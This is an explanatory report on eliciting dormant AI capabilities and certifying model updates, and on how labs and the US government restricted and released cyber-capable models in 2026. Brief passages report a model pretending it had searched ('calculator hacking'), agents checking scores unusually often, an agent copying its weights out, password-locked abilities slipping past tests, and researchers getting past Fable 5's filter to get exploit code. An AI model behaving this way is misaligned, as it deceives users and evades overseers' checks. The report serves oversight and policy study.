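A standard setup is fair for ranking models because every developer faces the same conditions, but it can be a poor measure of the most a model can do. The ARC-AGI-3 result shows that an allowance of 8 points, taken from the GPT-4 experiment, can be far too small. ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning on puzzles, though, so a dangerous ability wouldn't necessarily jump by the same amount. No model had reached 100% on the standard setup at the time, so C′ was unknown and nobody could calculate a compute-equivalent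 gain for the result.

Models can now also build the scaffolding. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model studied a type of puzzle about what people believe and intend, then wrote a scaffold to help a weaker model solve it. Over 72 runs, the weaker models' performance improved by a large and reliable amount. The gains were smaller for more capable models, and a scaffold could make a good model get wrong some answers it had previously got right. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the scaffolds, more reasoning effort usually produced better ones. Scaffolds written by models complicate testing before release, because the best scaffold for today's model may come from a model that doesn't exist yet.

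According to Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, fine-tuning a model can't fully replace testing it with scaffolding. For example, a model might only be able to say which stations are one stop away from a given station, but a short program that calls it repeatedly and keeps a list can determine whether a route of any length connects two stations. Gai and colleagues prove that a network of fixed depth cannot solve every problem of this type in a single pass, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computation. In their experiments, a small model with a scaffold clearly outperformed one trained on the scaffold's records. The limit is probably looser for models that write out their reasoning, since each written token is another pass through the network.

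### From a gain to a safety margin

Epoch AI suggested that developers use such gains to set a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting at a capability level below the dangerous one. The calculation goes roughly like this. Suppose that experts consider a model dangerous if it solves 60% of a set of tasks, and that scores rise by 15 points for every tenfold increase in training computing. If later enhancements could be worth a factor G, the margin in points is:

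margin = 15 × log₁₀(G)

For a factor of 20, the margin is 15 × 1.3, or 19.5 points. The developer should therefore treat any model that scores above 40.5% as if it could become dangerous.

The margin also lasts only a limited time. If the testers used the best methods available on the day of release, the gain from later methods starts at 1 and grows. The table shows how long each margin would last if that gain tripled or grew tenfold every year, two rates invented for illustration.

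| Gain allowed for | Margin | Highest acceptable score | Lasts at 3 times a year | Lasts at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5 points | 49.5% | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |
| 20 | 19.5 points | 40.5% | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 125 | 31.5 points | 28.5% | 4.4 years | 2.1 years |

In the last row, the developer assumes that three separate enhancements, each worth a factor of 5, multiply. If their effects partly overlap, the combined factor could be closer to 10. Nobody knows in general how well enhancements combine, and the acceptable score changes by more than 15 points depending on the answer. A single improvement as large as the one on ARC-AGI-3 would have used up almost all of even the largest margin.

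The real growth rate is just as uncertain. Eli and Joel tried to estimate it for SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, but their figures were very rough and they concluded that the available data were insufficient. They called for experiments on how enhancements combine and on tests of dangerous abilities in particular. The assumption of 15 points per tenfold increase is also a simplification, since a score can't exceed 100% and often rises slowly at first and then quickly.

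Even a well-calculated margin becomes outdated, because methods for finding and adding abilities improve while the model's weights stay the same. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can update the margin by retesting with newer methods, and some companies have rules about when to do so. A developer that has published the weights can also retest, but it can't withdraw the model if the result is bad. Legal thresholds based on training compute would rarely catch such improvements.

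### Can testers draw out everything before release?

If a developer could draw out everything a model might ever do, a regulator could approve later activations in advance. The best defence of this idea, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, makes the more modest argument that testers only have to outdo the people who might misuse the model, not every imaginable method. A test team of 100 full-time contractors has more labour and probably more skill than all the likely lone terrorists combined. When outside researchers publish a better way of fine-tuning or scaffolding, the testers can keep their lead by repeating the test with the new method.

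The experiments give this some support. Methods that needed few resources often unlocked the abilities, sometimes with a single example. OpenAI's researchers could also spend more on attacking gpt-oss than most criminals could.

But the argument covers only a fixed situation, as Redwood Research makes clear. A developer probably can't produce a stand-in for the work of "the entirety of the ML research community" over the coming years. Repeating the test solves this only while the weights stay secure and the developer can still respond. The comparison between the developer's labour and an attacker's is also weaker than it was, because an attacker with access to a strong model can have it write the scaffold. Having a hundred contractors is less of an advantage when the attacker is one person with a thousand AI agents. The comparison never covered governments.

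Testers may also underestimate a model if they train it on human demonstrations. If the model's best strategy is unlike a person's, this training could make it perform worse than it would by its own methods. Redwood Research notes that on one benchmark of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Reinforcement learning can search for strategies that differ from people's, but it works poorly when correct answers are rare, as the maths experiment showed.

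Full elicitation is therefore worth demanding, but its results are measurements as of a particular date. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that the best reason to restrict access to a powerful model is uncertainty about what others could get from it. It asks developers to publish each test's score along with its conditions, including the prompts, the scaffold and the fine-tuning budget. For GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, that would mean reporting both 70.3% and 100%, with a description of each setup.

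## Testing whether an update changed only what was declared

A developer that updates a model often has to show that the update changed what it was meant to change and nothing else. The FDA's change control plans and Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act both rest on the assumption that a company can show this. Doing so is difficult with language models, because one round of fine-tuning can alter answers on any subject. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) propose a statistical test for whether an update changed only what was intended, and try it on several hundred updates.

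### How the test works

The developer starts by declaring a change envelope, the set of inputs on which behaviour may change. In one of the experiments, a company wants its model to file science and technology news under business, and the envelope is all requests to classify a news article. The procedure then has four steps:

1. The developer writes down a rule for deciding whether a request is inside the envelope and publishes a hash of it, a short code computed from the text. If the developer later altered the rule, the code would no longer match.
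2. It trains the update.
3. It runs the old and new models on the same sample of real requests, without showing users the new model's answers.
4. It sets aside the requests inside the envelope and counts how often the two models decide differently on the rest.

Nobody needs to know the right answers, so the developer can use ordinary traffic without paying experts to label it.

The envelope mass, m, is the share of all traffic that falls inside the envelope. Leakage, λ, is the share of requests outside the envelope on which the update changes the decision. A certificate is a claim that leakage is at most ε. The procedure that issues it must have a probability of at most α, usually 5%, of passing an update whose leakage exceeds ε.

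The developer has to report the envelope mass with every certificate, because an envelope that covers all traffic would show no leakage whatever the update changed. It also has to commit to the envelope before training. Otherwise it could draw the boundary around whatever changed and report no leakage.

### Why a limit on total change is not enough

A regulator might prefer a simpler rule that caps the share of all decisions an update may change. That share has a declared and an undeclared part:

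total change = m × λᵢₙ + (1 − m) × λ

Here λᵢₙ is the share of decisions that change inside the envelope. For the news update, 8.9% of traffic was inside the envelope, and the new model decided differently on 23.7% of it. A successful update should change about that share, since the new rule affects only one of four news topics. The declared change is 0.089 × 0.237, or 2.1% of all traffic. A regulator that capped total change at 2% would have to reject the update even if it altered nothing else.

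Another update could refile none of the articles and change 2.3% of the decisions outside the envelope, yet have the same total of 2.1%, so the cap would not distinguish between the two updates.

A 5% cap would admit a perfectly contained version of the news update, but the cap has to rise with the size of the intended change. A developer that means to change 60% of decisions in a fifth of its traffic needs a cap of at least 12%, which would also admit an update that changed 15% of decisions in the rest of the traffic and none in that fifth.

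A limit on total change suits updates that are supposed to change nothing, such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that a new model can lose accuracy only on inputs where it disagrees with the old one. If they disagree on fewer than 1% of requests, accuracy cannot have fallen by more than one percentage point. In the experiments, this bound certified 56% of the harmless updates without any labels. For the others, people had to label only a sample of the disagreements. The guarantee does not cover open-ended answers that somebody has to judge.

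### How many requests the tester needs

Suppose the limit on leakage is 5%, the confidence level is 95%, and no decision outside the envelope changes during the test. If the tester fixes the number of requests in advance and looks at the result once, 59 requests are enough, because an update with 5% leakage would show no changes in 59 requests only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹).

Developers tend to check results as they arrive and stop testing when the numbers look good, which gives a bad update many chances to pass by luck. Usama and Qadir simulated a developer that recalculated a fixed-sample bound every five requests. The simulated developer wrongly certified 33% of updates that were exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5%.

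Their sequential bound stays valid however often the tester looks. It works like a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the claim that leakage is 5%, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If it is true, the chance that the gambler's fortune ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20. After t requests without a change, the fortune is:

1 ÷ [(t + 1) × 0.95ᵗ]

This comes to £19.90 after 157 requests and £20.80 after 158, so the tester can issue the certificate at the 158th. A second sequential test needs fewer requests but certifies only a limit that the developer chose beforehand.

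| Test | Unchanged requests needed for a 5% limit | For a limit of one in a million | Can the tester look early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | 59 | About 3.0 million | No |
| Sequential, limit chosen beforehand | 68 | About 3.5 million | Yes |
| Sequential, any limit | 158 | About 19.8 million | Yes |

These sample sizes are minimums, because almost every real update changes something outside its envelope. An update that changes the responses to 2.5% of requests outside its envelope, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of showing no changes in 59 requests. To pass such an update reliably, the tester needs a larger sample and a test that allows a few changes.

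A developer that audits several versions and releases the best one must also divide the permitted error (α) among them. Usama and Qadir allowed for four candidates per update, which cuts α for each from 5% to 1.25% and raises the minimum number of requests from 158 to 188. This addresses the problem of developers retraining until a version passes by luck, provided they declare every attempt.

### What ordinary updates changed

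The experiments covered six open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main traffic was about 34,000 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields, and a model's "decision" was the letter of the answer it ranked highest. Most updates used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

None of the ordinary LoRA updates qualified for even a 5% certificate. Of the decisions that the medical, legal and news updates changed, only about 7 to 36% were within the declared scope. The medical update to Qwen2.5-7B changed 22.1% of decisions on medical questions and 9.9% of decisions on everything else.

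Accuracy scores would not have revealed this. Outside medicine, the updated model was 1.1 points more accurate than before, yet 7.7% of its answers there had switched between right and wrong. Ten fine-tuned models published by other developers showed a similar pattern. One, adapted for Russian, changed 14.1% of decisions on English questions while its overall accuracy barely moved.

Of the three updates, the news update leaked the most, at 21.8% on Qwen. In the training questions, science and technology was always option D and business was always option C, so the model partly learned to prefer C to D and applied that preference to questions about law and medicine. Shuffling the options during training reduced leakage to 7.9%. A developer that described the original update as "file science news under business" would have been sincere, but the description would have missed the broader preference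 the model learned.

To declare a wider envelope instead, a developer would need to predict what else the update will change. Descriptions of an update's purpose were nearly useless for this. An AI judge that rated how closely each question matched the stated scope predicted the undeclared changes about as well as chance. A low-compute trial run of the training predicted them much better, but a developer using those forecasts would have had to declare 19 to 40% of its traffic to bring leakage down to 5%, so the declaration would hardly be meaningful.

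### Training the update to stay inside its envelope

Leakage closely followed one measurable quantity across 256 trained versions. This was the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's answer probabilities had moved from the old model's, on requests outside the envelope. The remedy, which Usama and Qadir call anchoring, adds that quantity to what the training tries to minimise:

training loss = task loss + β × average KL divergence from the old model

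At each step, the developer feeds the model some unlabelled requests along with the training examples and penalises it for departing from the old model's probabilities on those requests. The penalty has weight β, and the table gives the results for β = 1.

| Model and update | Intended gain without anchoring | With anchoring | Leakage without anchoring | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, medical | 2.2 points | 2.2 | 9.9% | 3.3% |
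| Qwen 7B, legal | 8.1 | 6.9 | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 7B, news | 82.7 | 84.3 | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama 8B, medical | 1.3 | 2.5 | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama 8B, legal | 8.8 | 11.7 | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 8B, news | 83.1 | 83.9 | 30.5% | 2.7% |

With a heavier penalty where necessary, all six updates received a 5% certificate after 200 to 1,750 requests, and did so again when the researchers retrained them and tested them on held-out questions. Anchored updates to the 72-billion-parameter model also passed, as did full fine-tuning at a low learning rate and most reinforcement learning updates. Simpler remedies removed too much of the intended change. Applying the Qwen news update at a quarter of its strength cut leakage to 4.4%, but the share of science articles it refiled rose by only 36 percentage points instead of 83.

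In a larger test on Qwen, anchoring lost part of the small medical gain, and it did not reliably bring another model, Mistral-7B, below the limit. It also mainly protects the kind of request used in training. Training the smallest model to solve maths problems changed 36% of its short factual answers. Anchoring on multiple-choice questions only reduced this to 29%, but adding short factual questions to the anchors reduced it to 12%.

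Small permitted changes can also add up over a series of updates, as changes in sensitivity can when a maker keeps retraining a medical device. The total drift outside all the declared envelopes is at most the sum of the leakages from each update, so after 20 updates at 5% each the limit reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. In practice the drift was smaller. After four successive anchored updates, Qwen differed from the original on 4.3% of undeclared requests, compared with 19% after four ordinary ones. A developer can get a tighter figure by comparing each new version directly with the original model.

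### Why open-ended chat defeats the test

The method needs a decision that stays the same as long as the model is unchanged. Long answers don't meet that condition because servers process requests in batches, and a different batch size causes tiny rounding differences that can change one word and then the words that follow. When Usama and Qadir reran unchanged models with a different batch size, a judging model rated 21% of Qwen's chat answers and 11% of Llama's as changed in substance. Fewer than 1% of multiple-choice decisions changed.

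Even an unchanged model gives different answers to 11% of requests from one run to the next, so it cannot pass a test that allows only 5% to change. Ordinary updates changed 40 to 51% of chat answers and anchored updates changed 23 to 36%, so anchoring helped, but no update could be certified even with a 10% limit. Developers could run models in a way that gives identical results for every batch size, or certify only the change beyond this background level. The researchers have not yet shown that either works. This gap is serious because most people use these models for chat.

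For chat, OpenAI estimates how often a new model will misbehave in particular ways, rather than counting every change. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to grade the replies. For types of prohibited content whose frequency later changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

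The largest error, a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers can probably reduce. These forecasts suit chat better than a leakage test does, but they don't provide a guarantee.

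### Freezing the model and letting the scaffolding change

Some developers could avoid the problem by not retraining the model. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, proposes this for AI agents that process credit applications. The weights stay fixed, and the system may edit only its scaffolding, meaning its instructions, tool use and order of checks. Each edit is text that an inspector can read, test and reverse. Before an edit goes live, an admission gate compares the edited system with the current one on past cases and records the result.

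The gate admits an edit only if it meets both conditions:

g − 1.96 × s > 0 and r ≤ 0.5%

Here g is the net reduction in the type of error the edit is meant to fix, s is the standard error of that reduction, and r is the share of previously correct cases that the edited system would get wrong.

Akhtyamov tested the gate on a simulated screening system that flags cases when a person with a risk marker, such as bad press, owns enough of a company. Partway through, the supervisor reinterprets the rule, and the system starts flagging too many cases. One proposed edit stopped the system from flagging people with a formal designation against their names. Among 4,561 cases that should have been cleared, the edit removed 287 false alarms and added 4, a net improvement of 6.2 percentage points with a lower bound of 5.5. The gate rejected the edit because it also got 864 of 6,696 previously correct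 cases (12.9%) wrong.

Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none increased errors on a set of cases it had not seen. Akhtyamov then replaced it with a simpler check that accepted any edit with fewer visible errors in recent work. This check admitted 550 edits, 309 of them harmful, and in 49 of the 90 runs the system ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. This happened because analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so the system could reduce its visible errors by flagging less.

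The gate also blocked some good edits. In the most difficult setting, it rejected the correct repair in half of the runs, because a large change to the rule met enough random errors to exceed the 0.5% limit. Raising the limit to 1% fixed this without admitting anything harmful. When the past cases still had their labels from before the reinterpretation, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals. If a test uses old behaviour as the standard, it will reject any change of rule, so somebody has to write down the new rule and relabel the records first.

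These results show that the gate's logic works under favourable conditions. All the data were synthetic, and no language model was used. A fixed rule with 2% random errors stood in for the agent, and a random search picked the proposed edits from a short list that always included the correct repair. The unseen cases came from the same records as the cases the gate used, so Akhtyamov calls the absence of harmful edits a weak test. Akhtyamov argues that a company could describe the permitted edits and the gate in its first assessment, which would make later edits planned changes under Article 43(4), but no supervisor has reviewed this argument.

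What users can do with a system can change even when the model's weights stay frozen. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) kept real language models frozen and changed only the software and instructions around them. In single runs, one model went from solving 24 of 52 programming tasks to 28, and another from 29 to 34. Sengupta describes such gates as selecting among behaviours the frozen model can already produce, so in this report's terms they can activate dormant capabilities.

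Edits can also interact, as feature flags do. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that one plausible new skill can combine with skills already installed to produce a harmful capability. For example, an agent that can read customer files could leak them once it gains the ability to send email. A gate would catch this only if it tested the whole system for that capability after each edit.

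### Traffic, rare acts and unknown abilities

A leakage certificate applies to the traffic the developer sampled. If every kind of request becomes at most w times as common as it was in the sample, the share of traffic affected by undeclared changes can grow at most w-fold. Suppose legal questions rise from 2% to 10% of requests after a law firm signs up. Then w is 5, and a certified limit of 5% becomes 25%. If a new kind of request was missing from the sample, the certificate sets no limit.

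This matters particularly for dormant capabilities, because activating one tends to bring new kinds of requests. Before a company switches on web browsing, its records contain few conversations in which the model browses. The company can use the old traffic to show that the update left existing answers unchanged, but it can learn little from that traffic about what the model will do with the browser. Williams and colleagues have the same concern about their forecasts.

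Averages can also hide a complete change in a small area. One update taught Qwen 400 false facts, such as where somebody was born. With anchoring, it leaked only 5.3% overall but changed 89% of answers to the same kinds of question about other people and things. Those questions made up 3.6% of the test traffic, so even changing every answer to them could fit within a 5% limit. The remedy is to certify important areas separately. In *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, Ariq and Shahid (2026) tried a stricter version on a small set of motion-sensor data. It limits the largest change among a set of protected examples instead of the average. Somebody still has to choose the examples, especially for rare hazards.

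A 5% limit is far too loose for catastrophic acts. On a service that handles 100 million undeclared requests a day, it allows 5 million changed decisions. A limit of one in a million would still allow 100 a day, and certifying it takes at least 3 million requests with no changes. Even multiple-choice decisions change in about 0.4 to 1.2% of cases when the model stays the same, so an unchanged model would fail a test that counts every change. A developer would have to count only dangerous acts, with a detector that almost never makes a mistake.

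By making assumptions, researchers can estimate rarer behaviour from a sample of the same size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated from the requests most likely to trigger a bad answer and could predict behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many requests as were tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one request in ten reaches the first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the sixth level has a probability of one in a million, yet each stage needs only a modest sample.

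The staged method needs a behaviour that comes in degrees. Eshra and colleagues used it on models that write far too much or repeat themselves, where a longer answer is measurably closer to the extreme. An agent that copies its own weights to an outside server may show no such gradual warning signs. The study's probabilities are for artificially generated prompts, so they are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

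The leakage test can detect an added ability that nobody knew to declare, because it counts every changed decision and the tester need not know what to look for. If ordinary requests bring the ability out, the changed answers will count as leakage. But a certificate allows some leakage, and the count does not distinguish a better recipe from instructions for a weapon, so somebody has to read the changed answers.

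Other unknown abilities would not affect the count. If the old model already had one and the update left it unchanged, the two models would agree on every request. A password-locked ability would also go unnoticed, because ordinary traffic doesn't contain the password. An update that installed one could have no measurable leakage and be certified after 158 requests.

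## How AI companies and governments have held back and unlocked abilities

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability in its model can still decide who can use it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had filters to block help with cyberattacks. Only selected organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, which had those filters lifted. For Fable 5 users, the model's hacking ability was dormant, much like Tesla's driving software before the owner pays for it. Three days after the release, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both versions.

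### Refusals, filters and identity checks

Developers usually start with refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Users can sometimes get around this training with techniques called jailbreaks, so developers add classifiers, smaller AI systems that filter both requests and answers. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

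The classifier has to separate requests that look much alike. A programmer who asks for help finding flaws in code may own it or may be planning to attack it. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the filter would still reach only harmless material. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so researchers lost the stronger model for much of their ordinary work.

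With its filters on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody tried to evade the filters. Outside testers who did try spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. An aircraft maker has to show that it has blocked every route to its deactivated code, whereas Anthropic could show only that skilled people had not yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at the launch that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

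Companies can also check the user. A security researcher proves who they are and what they work on, and the company then relaxes the filters for that account. For the riskiest abilities, a company may release the model only to users it selects. Companies can also turn off filters for one field at a time. For example, Anthropic planned to give some biologists Fable 5 with the biology filters off and the cyber filters still on. It also keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

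### Who got the cyber abilities

Anthropic began with chosen partners. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview under a programme named Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. By early June the model had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, CyberScoop reported. Access then widened in stages, apart from the interruption in June:

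| When | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | About 50 partners | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in 15 countries | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Existing partners | Mythos 5, without the cyber filters |
| 21 August | Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for checking code | Mythos 5's findings and suggested repairs |
| From version 5.1 | Vetted individuals and organisations | Mythos with looser filters for security or life sciences work |

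The organisations added in June came from industries such as power, healthcare and communications, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic declined to name them. Security teams now apply through its Cyber Verification Program, which covers several models besides the current Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

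The August release, announced in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), gave customers much less access to the model's abilities than the partners had. Customers of Claude Security receive a list of flaws and proposed repairs, and a person has to approve each repair, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. The model refuses customers' requests to steal data. A regulator could assess this product more easily than open access to the model, because the product has something close to an intended use.

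OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, was open to individuals from the start. From February 2026, security researchers could apply by verifying their identity, and companies could apply for whole teams. In April OpenAI widened the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, and offered the most thoroughly vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version fine-tuned to refuse fewer security tasks. Liu enrolled in OpenAI's programme and then applied to Anthropic's, and describes the two as similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

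However, they unlock the ability differently. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so measurements of what one can do without filters also apply to the other, and only the filters need separate tests. GPT-5.4-Cyber has new weights, so OpenAI could not assume that its tests of the ordinary model still applied.

### When a company has to test a released model again

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are their rules for testing and restricting dangerous models. These frameworks largely determine whether anyone measures how much a released model gains from better prompts and scaffolding.

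Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. Its examples include letting customers fine-tune a model, publishing the weights and adding significant new features. Before 2026, Anthropic's policy called for comprehensive tests after either a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Version 3.0, from February 2026, relies instead on reports about the risks of the company's models, due every three to six months.

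OpenAI's triggers work well for abilities that the company switches on itself, but less well when a customer writes better scaffolding, because OpenAI may not know about it. A rule that sets regular dates can catch such improvements, as long as the company reruns its tests with the latest methods instead of only updating the report.

Frameworks also leave companies a good deal of freedom. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. The scores measure companies' written commitments, so a company could be more or less careful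 in practice than its score suggests.

Companies can also change the promises. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, published in September, compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For eight of these revisions, the company had published some account of what it changed, such as a changelog or a blog post. These eight contained 392 material changes:

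- The company's account identified 140 clearly enough for a reader to learn what had changed and in which direction.
- It mentioned 134 only vaguely, for instance by naming the type of commitment.
- It did not mention the other 118 at all.

Companies did not disclose 252 of the 392 changes (64%) by a strict standard, or 118 (30%) by a lenient one. Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so weakenings made up just under half of all material changes. By the strict standard, companies did not disclose 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

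Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while its announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy made 86 material changes, 27 of which went unmentioned. One of the unmentioned changes dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A regulator overseeing dormant abilities would want something close to this list, because it names the abilities the company is watching for before they appear.

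Language models did much of the coding in the study, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models disagreed mostly about whether a vague mention counts as disclosure, so the lenient figure is probably more reliable. Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to hide anything. A marked-up copy showing every edit would largely solve the problem. Anthropic publishes one for most of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

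### The US government steps in

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", a label that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would assign with the help of classified cyber tests. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model, and choose those partners together with officials. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

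Ten days later, before the framework existed, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

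The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the researchers had got past the filter but had not reached the abilities reserved for Mythos 5. This account comes from Anthropic, which also says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

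According to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026), the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and institutions on 26 June. The government lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

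While the models were offline, Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that no such fix was possible, because a model that can write secure code can also recognise insecure code. The new classifier only partly addresses this objection. It blocks one technique and hinders ordinary programmers somewhat, but the model keeps the underlying ability, which anyone who gets around the filter can still use.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who was taking part. The company said it did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

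### Whether this is licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had argued this at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that after June every developer knew what the government could do to a company that refused a "voluntary" request. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it. By October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or whether participating companies could also share their models with other governments.

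People with different politics have concluded that the order created involuntary preapproval in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it that way. But the order's text expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement, and Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully create one without authority from Congress.

Both sides can be right, because one describes the law and the other its effect. The disclaimer covers only the part of the order in which it appears, so it does not limit export controls. Withdrawing Fable 5 was closer to a product recall, since the model was already on sale. GPT-5.6 is the better example of licensing, because OpenAI waited for the government's agreement before releasing it broadly.

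A normal licence, though, comes with published criteria and a way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the withdrawal arbitrary because it had neither. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to write the process into law. Conner calls for mandatory disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model.

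In November Anthropic held back its own models without being ordered to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The essay also said that training of the next model would be delayed by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The release pause keeps existing abilities from the public, whereas the training delay postpones the creation of new ones. In both cases Anthropic decides when the conditions for going ahead have been met, and it could change its mind.

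### Hosted models and published weights

Anthropic could obey the June order within hours because it controlled access to the models. If it had published the weights, the order would have done very little about copies people had already downloaded. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at particular chokepoints.

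A model keeps its refusal training when its weights are published, but the training is cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed it from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Customers can sometimes remove it from a hosted model through a fine-tuning service, but the company can notice and stop them.

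Open weights also have considerable benefits. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to anyone. Researchers can repeat each other's experiments and inspect the model independently, and developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Users depend less on a few suppliers, and no supplier or government can switch off their copy, whereas customers of Fable 5 lost access to it for nearly three weeks.

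Publishing a model may also help defenders more than the most capable attackers, who have other ways to get something similar. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this into a formula. Suppose a company withholds a model and a group finds an adequate substitute at an average rate of λ times a year. Compared with withholding, publication adds this much expected capability for the group after t years:

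added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute (λ = 0.95) and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years (λ = 0.70). Opportunistic attackers, who have few skills and little money, may never find one. The table gives the added capability as a share of q:

| Group | After 1 year | After 2 years |
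|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 39% | 15% |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 25% |
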